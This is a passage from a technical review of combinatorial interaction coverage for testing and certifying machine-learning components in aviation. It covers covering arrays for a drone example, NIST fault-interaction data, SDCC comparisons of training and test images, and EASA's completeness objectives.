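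A common way to generate an array is to add one factor at a time. For the drone, the algorithm would start with nine incomplete tests, one for each pair of wind and light values. It would then give each test the obstacle value that covers the most missing pairs, and add tests if any pairs were still missing. Finally, it would do the same for the radio link. This method is fast but does not always find the smallest array. NIST distributes a free tool, ACTS, that generates arrays for combinations of up to six factors. For a problem with 358 factors, where the usual algorithms can take too long, Kuhn and colleagues generated tests at random, measured their coverage and added more tests until coverage generally exceeded 98%.

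### Leaving out combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations are physically impossible, and others lie outside the ODD. Testers record these as constraints, and software rejects any test that breaks one. For example, the drone's operator might forbid night flights in strong wind. That leaves 53 pairs to cover and rules out test 9. Deleting test 9 would also remove the only examples of five permitted pairs, such as night with a tree. Two new tests cover those pairs (strong wind, day, tree, good link; and calm, night, tree, good link), so the array grows to ten tests.

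A forbidden combination can still happen. If the wind rises after dark, for example, the drone will be flying in conditions that the array omits, so the engineers need to test its behavior in those conditions separately.

Stefani and colleagues derived their constraints for VerticalCAS from the way aircraft move. They assumed that the intruder flies level and that the own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. At that maximum rate, the own aircraft covers about 533 feet in 10 seconds, so an intruder more than about 633 feet above or below it cannot come within 100 feet vertically in that time. This exclusion depends only on physical limits, so it holds whatever the network advises.

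They also excluded encounters where the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, for instance when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. They regard these as non-critical, which assumes that the network works correctly. A faulty network could output an instruction to climb, which might turn a harmless encounter into a dangerous one, and the remaining tests would not cover that error.

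### Measuring tests that already exist

Most organisations already have a large set of tests. They can measure its interaction coverage and add tests for the missing combinations. They can also use the same measure to compare training data with test data.

Kuhn and colleagues distinguish total coverage, the share defined above, from simple coverage, the share of groups of t factors for which every combination of values appears in the tests. If the drone's engineers ran only the first six tests, total pair coverage would be 36/54, or 67%. Simple pair coverage would be zero, because six tests cannot contain all nine pairs of values for any two factors. An applicant who quotes a coverage figure therefore has to specify whether it is total or simple.

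Kuhn and colleagues prove that tests which satisfy MC/DC for a decision cover at least (1 + t)/2ᵗ of the t-way combinations of its conditions. The four tests of the landing gear horn meet this minimum exactly, covering nine of the 12 pairs (75%) and four of the eight triples (50%). One of the missing pairs is flight below 500 feet with flaps set for landing, which occurs on an ordinary approach.

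Kuhn also links combination coverage to code coverage. Suppose the tests cover at least a share M of the possible combinations for every group of t factors, and at least a share B of the possible combinations triggers each branch of the program. If M + B is greater than 1, the tests must run every branch, because the untested combinations are too few to include all those that trigger any given branch. This result is useful for the ordinary code around a network but hardly for the network itself.

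NIST developed these measures to analyse tests of spacecraft software. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei) describes a system with 82 variables, 75 of which had two possible values. Engineers had written 7,489 tests for normal operation, fault scenarios and performance, without aiming for any level of interaction coverage. The tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs.

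NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives total coverage for this system and for other conventionally designed test sets:

| System | Pairs | Triples | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control (the 82 variables) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% |
| Spacecraft component control | 96.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 65.8% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 69.7% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |

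The aircraft tests did well partly because the system had only seven factors. The two largest spacecraft variables had six values each, so covering every pair takes at least 36 tests, and a set designed to cover all pairs would probably not need many more. The spacecraft result is more surprising because the engineers wrote about 200 times that many tests and still missed 6% of the pairs, presumably because they repeated the same combinations. These figures measure only the missing combinations, not how many faults went undetected as a result.

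The percentages also depend on the list of possible values for each variable. NIST's measurement tool can take this list from the tests, but then it doesn't count untested values as missing. An assessor might ask whether the three spacecraft variables with a single value stay constant in flight.

### Why testers stop at small combinations

The argument for testing pairs or triples of conditions, instead of every full combination, is based on past software failures. Some faults appear whenever one factor has a certain value, while others appear only when several factors combine, such as a pressure below 10 and a volume above 300. Starting in 1999, NIST researchers reviewed failure records and counted how many factors were involved in each failure.

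| Software | Faults that needed one factor | Faults that needed one or two |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (15 years of recalls) | 65% | 96% |
| NASA distributed database | 67% | 93% |
| Web server | About 40% | About 70% |

The medical device figures come from Kuhn, the NASA figures from NIST, and the web server figures from LogiGear Magazine, a software testing periodical. Counting faults that needed three factors raises the NASA figure to 98% and the web server figure to almost 90%. Kuhn reports that no failure in any of the collections involved more than six factors.

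If no fault takes more than t factors to trigger, tests that include every t-way combination will trigger every fault. Nobody knows the maximum number of factors in advance, but the data suggest it is between four and six. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* therefore argues that covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to testing everything, though it concedes that this coverage cannot guarantee finding every defect. Stefani and colleagues report that EASA's guidance on machine learning anticipates a lower level, coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters.

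The argument also depends on someone noticing when a test fails. NIST points out that 1,000 generated inputs are of little help to a tester who does not know how the system should respond to them.

The fault data also have weaknesses. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls an early set of studies "certainly not conclusive". The only one of these studies on aviation software used a module of TCAS, the current collision avoidance system. Researchers had inserted the module's faults on purpose, so the study is poor evidence of the faults that aviation programmers make by accident.

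The records also contain only faults that somebody found and explained, and a failure that needs seven unusual conditions is hard to find. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, suggest that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to need more factors. Kuhn also notes that simple faults become rarer as people test and use a program, so the remaining faults involve more factors. The NASA data came from early testing. Aircraft software is tested extensively before approval, so its remaining faults may need larger combinations than the table shows.

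### Whether a neural network fails in the same way

Failures in ordinary code involve few factors, plausibly because most of the *if* statements that programs use to make decisions check only one or two conditions. Kuhn's model of how faults change during testing starts from the number of conditions in each branch, and its curves come close to the recorded data.

A neural network has no such statements about wind or light. Its errors can depend on small changes to many pixels at once, as adversarial examples show. The explanation for the pattern in ordinary software therefore does not apply to neural networks. Kuhn lists it as an open research question whether the failures of autonomous systems also involve only a few factors.

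Accidents with automated cars offer some evidence, but it is difficult to count factors after the fact. In a 2023 presentation, Kuhn described a camera's failure to recognise a white truck against a bright sky as a two-factor failure. In 2024, he listed what appears to be the same crash as a four-factor failure, adding the height of the trailer and its position across the road. Pair coverage would have included the fatal combination under the first count, but the tests would have needed 4-way coverage under the second. Because more factors can always be added to the description of an accident, establishing which ones were necessary requires experiments that change one condition at a time.

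There is a second difficulty, which would remain even if networks did fail on small combinations. As explained earlier, a network that passes on one image may still fail on a similar one. "A wire at dusk" describes millions of different images, and a network may recognise the wire in most of them. If it misses a share p of the images, then m independent tests of that combination have a probability of

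1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

of revealing the problem. With p = 5%, a single test has a 5% chance, and it takes 59 tests to reach 95%. A covering array guarantees only one.

This affects what a passing test means. In the same presentations, Kuhn labels the combinations included in the tests as those for which the code, or the model, works. Stefani and colleagues more cautiously treat coverage as a sign that someone has tested a region, not that the model behaves correctly throughout it. Their reading is the right one for learned components. Interaction coverage can identify conditions that nobody has tried, but the claim that such testing is effectively exhaustive has no support yet for these components.

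### Turning a row into a simulated flight

Engineers must add details to each row of a covering array before a simulator can run it as a test. For test 7, they must choose the speed and direction of the "strong" wind, the thickness and height of the wire, and how many radio messages the "weak" link loses. They must also set a starting position, a route and a pass criterion, such as staying at least three metres from the wire.

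*Challenging Autonomy with Combinatorial Testing* (Diemert, Casey and Robertson, 2023) proposes a framework called CACTus. According to Stefani and colleagues, it systematically models the ODD as a set of inputs and derives a manageable number of scenarios from them. Experts help reduce the number further. Stefani and colleagues criticize the framework for not measuring whether the scenarios reflect how often conditions occur.

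At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Stefani and colleagues generated collision avoidance scenarios from ODD descriptions. They connected the HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS networks to FlightGear, an open-source flight simulator, and generated random encounters that began about 55 seconds before the closest approach. About 30 seconds before the closest approach, an automatic function began to fly the manoeuvres that the networks advised.

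The simulations produced 1.97 million rows of data for each system. For VerticalCAS, those rows covered fewer than 4% of the 192,000 combinations of altitude, vertical rate and time. The researchers had not designed the encounters for coverage, and successive rows from one encounter are nearly alike, so the number of rows is a poor measure of variety. Their later method lists the missing combinations and converts them back into physical values for new scenarios. Engineers then run those scenarios and repeat the count.

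Most other published examples involve cars. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* lists several projects that start from an ontology, a structured description of the objects around a vehicle and how they relate. Software converts the ontology into factors and values, builds a covering array, and passes the resulting scenarios to a simulator. Another project adds a simple trajectory planner to check that the other vehicles could make the movements a scenario calls for. A drone project would need a similar check, because a combination that looks reasonable in a table may be impossible for any aircraft to fly.

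When a simulated flight fails, the engineers must work out which conditions were responsible. Suppose only test 9 fails. Each of its four values also occurs in tests that passed, so no single value is likely to be the cause, but any of its six pairs or four triples, or the full combination, could be. JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found that covering arrays generally make failures hard to diagnose because they pack as many combinations as possible into each test. Base-choice tests are easier to interpret because each one differs from the easy flight in a single factor.

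### Random tests and searches

The simplest alternative to a covering array is to choose the values at random. Nine random tests of the drone would cover about 65% of the pairs on average, compared with 100% for the array. A covering array has a large advantage only for combinations of the size it was built for. For triples, the random tests would cover about 29% on average, compared with 33% for the array.

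The advantage over random testing also depends on how much the last few combinations matter. For ten factors with four values each, NIST needed 151 tests to cover all triples, while random generation required more than 900. But 151 random tests would cover about 91% of the triples on average. If an authority accepted 90% coverage, random tests would do nearly as well, and they are easier to produce.

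Search-based testing uses the result of each test to choose the next. A search might begin with a few random flights, keep the ones that came closest to an obstacle, alter them slightly and repeat. This can find severe failures quickly when small changes in the conditions change the outcome gradually. In one driving study in NIST's list, a search that learned which regions of the search space were dangerous found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary evolutionary search. However, if a search finds no failures, the engineer has no clear statement of what it examined.

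Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, also considers how likely a failure is. It treats the disturbances in a simulated encounter, such as sensor errors and manoeuvres by the other pilot, as a sequence of moves x₁, x₂, … and looks for the collision with the largest value of

Σ log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of each move given what has happened so far. A learning algorithm runs the encounter many times, with a reward for reaching a collision and a penalty for each improbable move. The result is a likely way for the system to fail, which helps designers decide what to fix first. The method needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, whereas a covering array gives a one-in-a-million combination the same weight as an everyday one.

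Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared combinatorial, search-based and random testing on automated driving systems. According to NIST, combinatorial tests that covered all triples found every type of fault on the researchers' list. Search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment, although all three methods revealed some faulty behaviour. Combinatorial testing also had the highest interaction coverage, as expected, since it is the only one of the three designed for it.

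The study gives some reason to use a covering array when the goal is to find many kinds of fault, but it does not show that testing three-way combinations is enough for aircraft. A drone moves in three dimensions, wind pushes it off course, and a conflict between aircraft can develop over a minute, so the factors and faults will differ from those on a road. Klück and colleagues also say that their conclusion depends on a suitable model of the environment. An aviation version of the experiment would need to test each method in the same simulator with the same number of runs, and count distinct faults instead of failed tests.

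The methods also work well together. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses covering arrays for discrete factors, such as the model of a car, and a search for continuous ones, such as its path. The requirements are written in a formal language so that software can decide whether a run has passed. One requirement is that the car must classify an object correctly within one second after the object becomes visible to a laser sensor. For the drone, the nine tests could serve as starting points, and a search could vary the wind speed and angle of approach within each.

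Tuncali and colleagues test the whole vehicle, because a control system can tolerate some errors by a single component. A drone that misses a wire in one image may see it in the next and still turn in time. But a detector with a good average score may fail on several images in a row, which is far more dangerous.

### The choice of factors, bins and simulator

All these coverage figures depend on a list of factors that people wrote. The drone's list omits the direction of the sun. If a low sun behind a wire blinds the camera, the tests could cover every combination of all four factors without producing the problem. Kacker and colleagues similarly note that some bugs depend on indirect factors, and that combinatorial tests can find these bugs only if those factors happen to be present during testing. Incident reports and flight trials can suggest additions to the list, but no calculation can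 show that it is complete.

A list of fixed conditions also leaves out the order of events. The drone may behave differently if the radio link fails before it notices the wire than if it fails afterwards, yet both flights belong to the same row. Kuhn mentions arrays that cover sequences of events as a possible extension. Engineers could also make the order a factor, but this would require more tests.

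The choice of bins matters just as much. Stefani and colleagues warn that large bins can hide dangerous gaps, while small ones create too many combinations to manage. They made their altitude bins 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. This is a sensible physical scale, but a network's output can change within a much smaller distance. For the drone, a single test at 8 metres per second might count as covering every "moderate" wind from 5 to 10. The engineers can reduce this risk by testing near the edges of each bin, as Hayhurst and colleagues recommend for thresholds in code, and by dividing a bin wherever nearby tests give different results.

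Most of these tests would run in a simulator, which may leave out the interactions that the array is meant to test. A real drone tilts into a strong wind, which can turn its antenna away from the operator and weaken the radio link. If the simulator calculates wind and radio strength separately, a test with strong wind and a weak link counts towards pair coverage even though the simulated wind has no effect on the link. Tuncali and colleagues raise the same concern about simplified sensor models, because a vehicle's movement changes what its sensors can detect. For example, a hard turn affects the useful range of a sensor on a car's roof. Because the covering array has only nine tests, engineers could fly some or all of them with a real drone and compare the results with the simulation.

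## Interaction coverage of training and test data

Engineers can apply the same count to the images that trained a network, treating each image as a test, to list the combinations of conditions missing from the training data. A gap in this data means that no example of the combination shaped the network's weights, whereas a gap in a list of tests means that nobody has checked the combination. The network may still handle a missing combination correctly, because networks can generalise beyond their examples. The count is therefore useful as safety evidence only if networks make more errors on combinations missing from their training data.

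Coverage is also less meaningful for training data than for tests of ordinary software. In ordinary software, a fault that depends on a combination of inputs usually appears the first time a test includes that combination, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a combination appearing only once in the training data may not influence a network.

### Comparing two sets of images

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for comparing two data sets, now known as set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC). For sets A and B, it is the share of A's t-way combinations that B lacks:

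SDCC(A \ B) = t-way combinations in A but not in B / t-way combinations in A

A score of 0 means B contains every combination in A, and a score of 1 means B contains none of them. Despite the name, a high score indicates poor coverage.

Suppose a company has trained a runway detector on images from the south of a country and wants to use it in the north. It describes each image by three factors and finds these kinds of image:

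| Region | Light | Surroundings | Runway surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | Day | Grass | Asphalt |
| South | Day | Snow | Asphalt |
| South | Dusk | Grass | Asphalt |
| South | Day | Grass | Concrete |
| North | Day | Snow | Asphalt |
| North | Dusk | Snow | Asphalt |
| North | Day | Snow | Concrete |

Three factors with two values each give 12 possible pairs. The southern images contain nine of them and the northern images seven, with five in common. So:

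SDCC(north \ south) = 2/7 = 29%

SDCC(south \ north) = 4/9 = 44%

The 29% consists of two pairs that are missing from the detector's training data: snow at dusk, and snow around a concrete runway. The 44% consists of the four pairs that include grass, which the detector was trained on but will not need in the north. If the company had trained on northern images and moved south, the 44% would be the worrying figure. Anyone who quotes an SDCC score therefore has to give its direction.

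Neither score depends on the number of images. The company could add 10,000 more daylight pictures of asphalt runways and grass without changing either one.

### Where the factors come from

In a simulated drone flight, the factors are settings that an engineer chose. With images, combinations of individual pixel values mean little, so engineers have to describe each one with a few factors before measuring interaction coverage.

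The easiest source of factor values is metadata, the information stored with each image. LARD is a public set of runway images for research on automated landing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that LARD's metadata include the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude, and an estimated time of day, but nothing about weather or lighting. A count based on these factors could show full coverage of distance and bank angle even if the data set contained no images of fog.

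Dario and colleagues also found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within the approach path they had chosen as the detector's ODD. These 7,868 images showed 27 runways. If the runway is not one of the factors, a combination can look well covered even when hundreds of its images show the same runway. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha et al. (2026) divided the approach path into segments and extended the ODD to airports with several runways, which gives engineers more factors to count.

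People can also label what an image shows, such as snow or a parked aircraft. These labels can supply information missing from the metadata, but a count that uses them has to wait until someone has labelled the images from the new region.

Software can measure properties such as brightness and colour in every image without needing labels, but different scenes can have the same values. An image might be dark because of dusk, a cloud's shadow or a badly set camera, and the coverage count would treat all three as the same condition.

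Learned features come from another network, such as an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Similar images tend to get similar numbers, so engineers can divide the range of numbers into regions and use the region as a factor. This may capture differences that nobody thought to name, but if a region contains no images, engineers can't tell what kind of images to collect to fill it.

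Lanus and Freeman (2025) warn in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that including unimportant factors can make a coverage score misleading, as can omitting important ones.

### Auditing a training set

An audit checks the data for missing pairs before training begins. Some of the most useful pairs combine a condition with the correct answer. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a network that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, because its training images lacked huskies in snow. They suggest that a network could similarly learn to look for a runway instead of the aircraft on it, and then miss the aircraft when snow hides the runway. An audit would list "husky, snow" as a missing pair, even if the data contained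 many images of huskies and many of snow.

NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, teaches engineers to do such audits with a tool called CODEX, which can also plot a model's performance against the coverage of its data.

An audit can count how often each combination occurs as well as whether it occurs. In a 2025 pilot study, Lanus and colleagues made some combinations much more common than others in a public data set and trained several older kinds of model on it. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and adding data did not always undo the effect. An even spread of combinations is therefore not a reliable target.

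*Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) uses the frequencies of feature combinations to find those that distinguish one class from another. Using these combinations to decide which features to keep gave results comparable to those of principal component analysis, a standard method, and easier to explain. An auditor could check these combinations for shortcuts, such as recognizing wolves by the snow behind them.

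### Choosing a test set

A randomly chosen test set contains much the same combinations as the training set. Engineers can use SDCC to choose harder test images. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried this on handwritten digits, training a small network on 9,000 upright images and testing it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees.

The experiment used four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has (four bins), and its region in an autoencoder's output (one of 25 squares). An image counted as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values was absent from the upright images.

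| Rotation | Accuracy | SDCC(upright \ rotated) | SDCC(rotated \ upright) | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

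Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error. The correlation is clear for SDCC(upright \ rotated), but that score counts combinations from the training images that are missing from the test images, like the grass pairs in the runway example. SDCC(rotated \ upright) counts combinations that are new to the network. It is 7% at both 95% and 20% accuracy, so it would have been almost useless for predicting accuracy on rotated digits.

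The comparison between covered and uncovered images is stronger evidence because it holds the rotation fixed. At every angle, the network did worse on the uncovered images, so SDCC did select harder tests. But at 90 degrees, the network still misread 79% of the covered images, and these accounted for about two-thirds of all its errors.

The correlation also depended on one factor, the autoencoder region. It disappeared when Cody and colleagues left that factor out, because rotation hardly changes the amount of ink or the number of loops. They could add a factor that responded to rotation because they knew rotation was the problem, but with a new airport, engineers may not know what has changed.

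Cody and colleagues present their findings as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But Li and colleagues measured coverage inside the network, so the two results do not conflict.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for the same link in six tabular datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three standard classifiers on random 80% samples and split the remaining rows into those classified correctly and those classified incorrectly. For each group, they calculated the share of the training combinations that was missing. The two groups' scores differed in nearly every case, which Cody and Freeman took as evidence that SDCC can be used to predict errors.

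They also tried metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. Across six data sets and three combination sizes, it widened the difference between the groups in 10 of 18 cases, did not change it significantly in five and reduced it in three. All three reductions were on the rice data.

Group size is a likely alternative explanation. For the rice data, one classifier was 92% accurate, so it misclassified about 60 of the 762 test rows and classified about 700 correctly. Sixty rows contain fewer combinations than 700, so they lack more of the training combinations even if the errors are random. This would also explain why Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, which make fewer errors. Comparing the misclassified rows with an equally large random sample of correctly classified ones would remove the problem.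 The metric learning also had the advantage of using the test rows' labels, which an engineer would not have in practice.

### Judging whether a model will transfer

The experiment that introduced SDCC used satellite images from California, some of which contained aircraft. Kuhn reports that one set had 21,151 images from the south of the state and the other had 10,849 from the north. A network trained on the southern images performed worse on the northern ones, but the performance of a network trained on the smaller northern set did not drop on the southern images.

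In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) used 12 factors, which were the average and the variance of six colour measurements, such as redness and brightness. They divided each factor into three bins and paired each of the 36 resulting values with the label "plane" or "no plane", which gave 72 possible pairs.

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
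| Pairs present | 60 of 72 (83%) | 67 of 72 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

The scores match the results. The northern images contained eight pairs absent from the southern network's training data, while the southern images contained only one pair absent from the northern network's. All eight pairs involved aircraft, either in dark images or in images with widely varying colours. These gaps are a plausible reason for the southern network's errors, and an engineer could use them to decide which images to collect.

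Still, the experiment made only one comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the harder direction. Four of the eight pairs also largely duplicate one another, since they record low red, green, blue and overall brightness. And because every pair includes a label, someone had to label the northern images before calculating the score. Kuhn says that much more work is needed to understand how such scores relate to accuracy.

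### Choosing what to label next

If a network does poorly in a new region, engineers can label some local images and retrain it. They can use SDCC to prioritize images that contain missing combinations. Cody and colleagues tried this on the California images in 2020, using combinations of five factors. The southern network was 93% accurate in the north. Adding 146 northern images chosen for their missing combinations of image properties and labels raised this to 96%, compared with 95% for 146 random images. When they also counted combinations without labels, they chose 157 images and reached 97%, again compared with 95% for random images.

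The comparison favours the chosen images, because the researchers trained on them and then removed them from the northern test set. If they were unusually hard, the remaining test was easier. Removing about 150 hard images from 10,849 could alone raise the measured accuracy by more than a percentage point, which is most of the reported advantage. Testing both networks on the same images would have avoided this.

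In the 2022 digit experiment, however, retraining the network only on uncovered images did not improve its accuracy on rotated digits. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample gave worse results than random selection alone. Choosing images from any autoencoder region that contained an uncovered image worked better. Cody and colleagues suggest that isolated edge cases may distort the network's boundaries between classes.

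Active learning repeats this selection many times, adding a batch of labels and retraining the model after each round. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) compared seven selection rules on six public data sets with 414 to 28,066 rows each. When a rule needed a model to guide selection, they used a random forest, a collection of decision trees. They then reused the labels to train a single decision tree and a support vector machine, another common classifier. The scores below are medians across the data sets, and a higher score means better performance relative to the other rules.

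| Rule for choosing the next rows | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Rows the model is least sure of | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Rows on which three models are least sure | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Rows with the most missing combinations | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uncertainty multiplied by missing combinations | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

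Choosing data to label by missing combinations alone worked poorly, and for two of the three classifiers it did worse than random choice. Multiplying the measure of missing combinations by the model's uncertainty selected the best labelled data for reuse with a different classifier. That could suit aviation, where a supplier may replace a network long after someone has paid for the labels. However, the relative scale exaggerates small differences. The combined rule's actual performance ranged from 0.7% below random choice to 6.5% above it, and none of the models was a neural network.

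### Leaving combinations out on purpose

All these studies compared data that already differed in several ways. A better test removes one combination from the training data, keeps everything else the same and measures whether errors on that combination increase. Lanus, Lee and Freeman did this in 2024 with RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. They built training sets of equal size that each excluded one combination, trained a new network on each, and tested all the networks on the same set, which included every combination. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the exclusion had no effect.

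| Factor in the excluded combinations | Precision (share of detections that were right) | Recall (share of aircraft found) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of landscape | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Satellite's viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

Lanus and colleagues found no significant difference in control runs that kept the combinations in the training data, so the combinations were probably not harder in themselves. With ten comparisons, a strict significance threshold would be 0.005, which only landscape and hour of day meet. The p-values do not measure how many more aircraft the networks missed, but the experiment is still the best evidence here that gaps in coverage cause errors on aviation-related images, and it shows that some gaps matter much more than others. The images come from satellites, so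 the experiment would need to be repeated with images from an aircraft's camera.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that testing every pair of factors this way requires a separate model for each pair, so the number of models grows with the square of the number of factors. Twenty factors would require at least 190 models.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on artificial images to recognise two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour, but showed them only some of the combinations. Accuracy on the unseen combinations improved when the training images included a greater variety of combinations, but not when there were simply more images of the same ones.

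They also proved that full pair coverage is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose a network represents each image internally as a list of numbers, and the list for a combination is the sum of one list for each property. The network could then work out a pair it has never seen from three that it has:

(dusk, snow) = (dusk, grass) + (day, snow) − (day, grass)

The southern training images contain all three pairs on the right. For networks with this structure, Uselis and colleagues show that two combinations per value are enough. With ten kinds of light and ten kinds of surroundings, that means 20 pairs instead of 100.

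However, networks developed this structure only when their training data were already diverse, and large pretrained models had it only in part. The researchers also chose the best version of each network by its score on the unseen combinations, which an applicant could not do for conditions it had never recorded. Some conditions also interact physically, like the wet paving and low sun in the garden-landing example, and a network may not be able to infer the glare they produce together from examples of each condition alone.

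*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that generate images. When objects varied in size and position, size accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 46.3% to 99.7% as coverage rose from 25% to 75%. Adding more samples of each combination did not consistently help. When objects varied in shape and number, accuracy did not improve with coverage, and shapes were right only 10% of the time at 75% coverage. So even in a laboratory, no single coverage percentage guarantees good results on the missing combinations.

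### Volume and distance as other explanations

Some of these results count against the simpler explanation that networks make fewer errors just because they have more training data. In the California experiment, the network with twice as much data transferred worse. In other experiments, extra images of familiar combinations did not help.

Some studies vary coverage and data volume together. In another part of the 2022 digit study, Cody and colleagues trained one network on 9,000 digits, all rotated by 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first network was about 73% accurate and the second about 85%. The second network's training set had better coverage, but it also had a third more images and included one of the three test angles.

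Distance is a more serious rival. An image may be difficult because it is unlike the training images overall, whether or not it contains a new combination. Learning theory supports this idea with a bound that Cody and colleagues used in 2020:

error in the new region ≤ error in the training region + distance between the regions + a constant

No comparable theorem supports SDCC. The researchers used an autoencoder to measure distances between the California images and reported that misclassified images lay further from the training data. A group of unusual northern aircraft images stood out on both distance and SDCC, but the researchers left open whether the two measure the same thing.

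In the digit study, missing combinations and distance from the training data overlap by design. A rotated 7 may count as uncovered because the autoencoder places it where no upright 7 lies, so being uncovered is a rough measure of distance. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing error rates on images equally far from the training data, some with missing combinations and some without, but none of the experiments described here did so.

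Dario and colleagues describe distance as at best a rough proxy for error, since a network can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. Distance also gives engineers less to act on than a coverage count does. If a coverage count shows that snow at dusk is missing, the company can photograph northern runways on winter evenings or exclude those conditions from the ODD. A large distance score would indicate that the northern images are unusual, but someone would still have to work out why.

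## Completeness: covering the operational design domain

A coverage count can show that a set of runway images lacks snow at dusk only if someone has decided which combinations the set should contain. EASA has begun to set out what applicants should cover for learned components in European aircraft. It calls the goal completeness, meaning that data or tests leave no relevant part of the operational design domain (ODD) empty.

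### What EASA asks for

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) is the second issue of its concept paper on AI. It lists numbered objectives and, for many of them, an "anticipated means of compliance", which is a method that EASA expects to accept. Four of these deal with completeness:

| Objective | What it applies to | What EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 (method DM-07-1) | Training, validation and test data | A review of completeness against the requirements and the ODD |
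| DM-08 | Test data | Coverage of the whole ODD, "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" |
| LM-16 | The trained model | An evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", and coverage of the whole ODD when checking stability |
| IMP-12 | The finished component | An evaluation of performance with the same coverage of pairs |

For DM-07-1, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each operating parameter, and counting the data points in each box. For the garden-landing drone, one box might hold every image taken 5 to 10 metres above wet grass in bright light.

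The other three checks belong to a stage that EASA calls "verification of verification". Like structural coverage in DO-178C, they assess the tests themselves. IMP-12 repeats the check on pairs after engineers move the network to the aircraft's computer. In LM-16, stability means that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't cause large changes in the output.

EASA says applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement. It doesn't specify how wide a box should be, how many points it should contain, or what counts as covering a pair. It draws on MLEAP, a two-year European research project, for the choice of methods, and EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* proposes a grid for selecting them.

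Two later EASA drafts may change the wording of the four clauses in Issue 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. EASA says it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a human present. The other draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's summaries of the two drafts don't mention bin sizes or pairs of parameters, so it is unclear from them whether the four clauses will remain. Stefani and colleagues were still using the Issue 2 clauses in August 2026.

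### Pairs of parameters or pairs of values

The phrase "all pairs of ODD parameters" has at least two meanings, and "the whole ODD" suggests a stricter requirement than either. VerticalCAS illustrates how much these requirements differ. In their completeness study, Stefani and colleagues divided the system's five variables into 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for the time to closest approach and nine for the previous advisory.

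| Interpretation | Items to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Examine every pair of parameters | 10 | Undefined |
| Include every pair of values | 19,280 | 6,000 |
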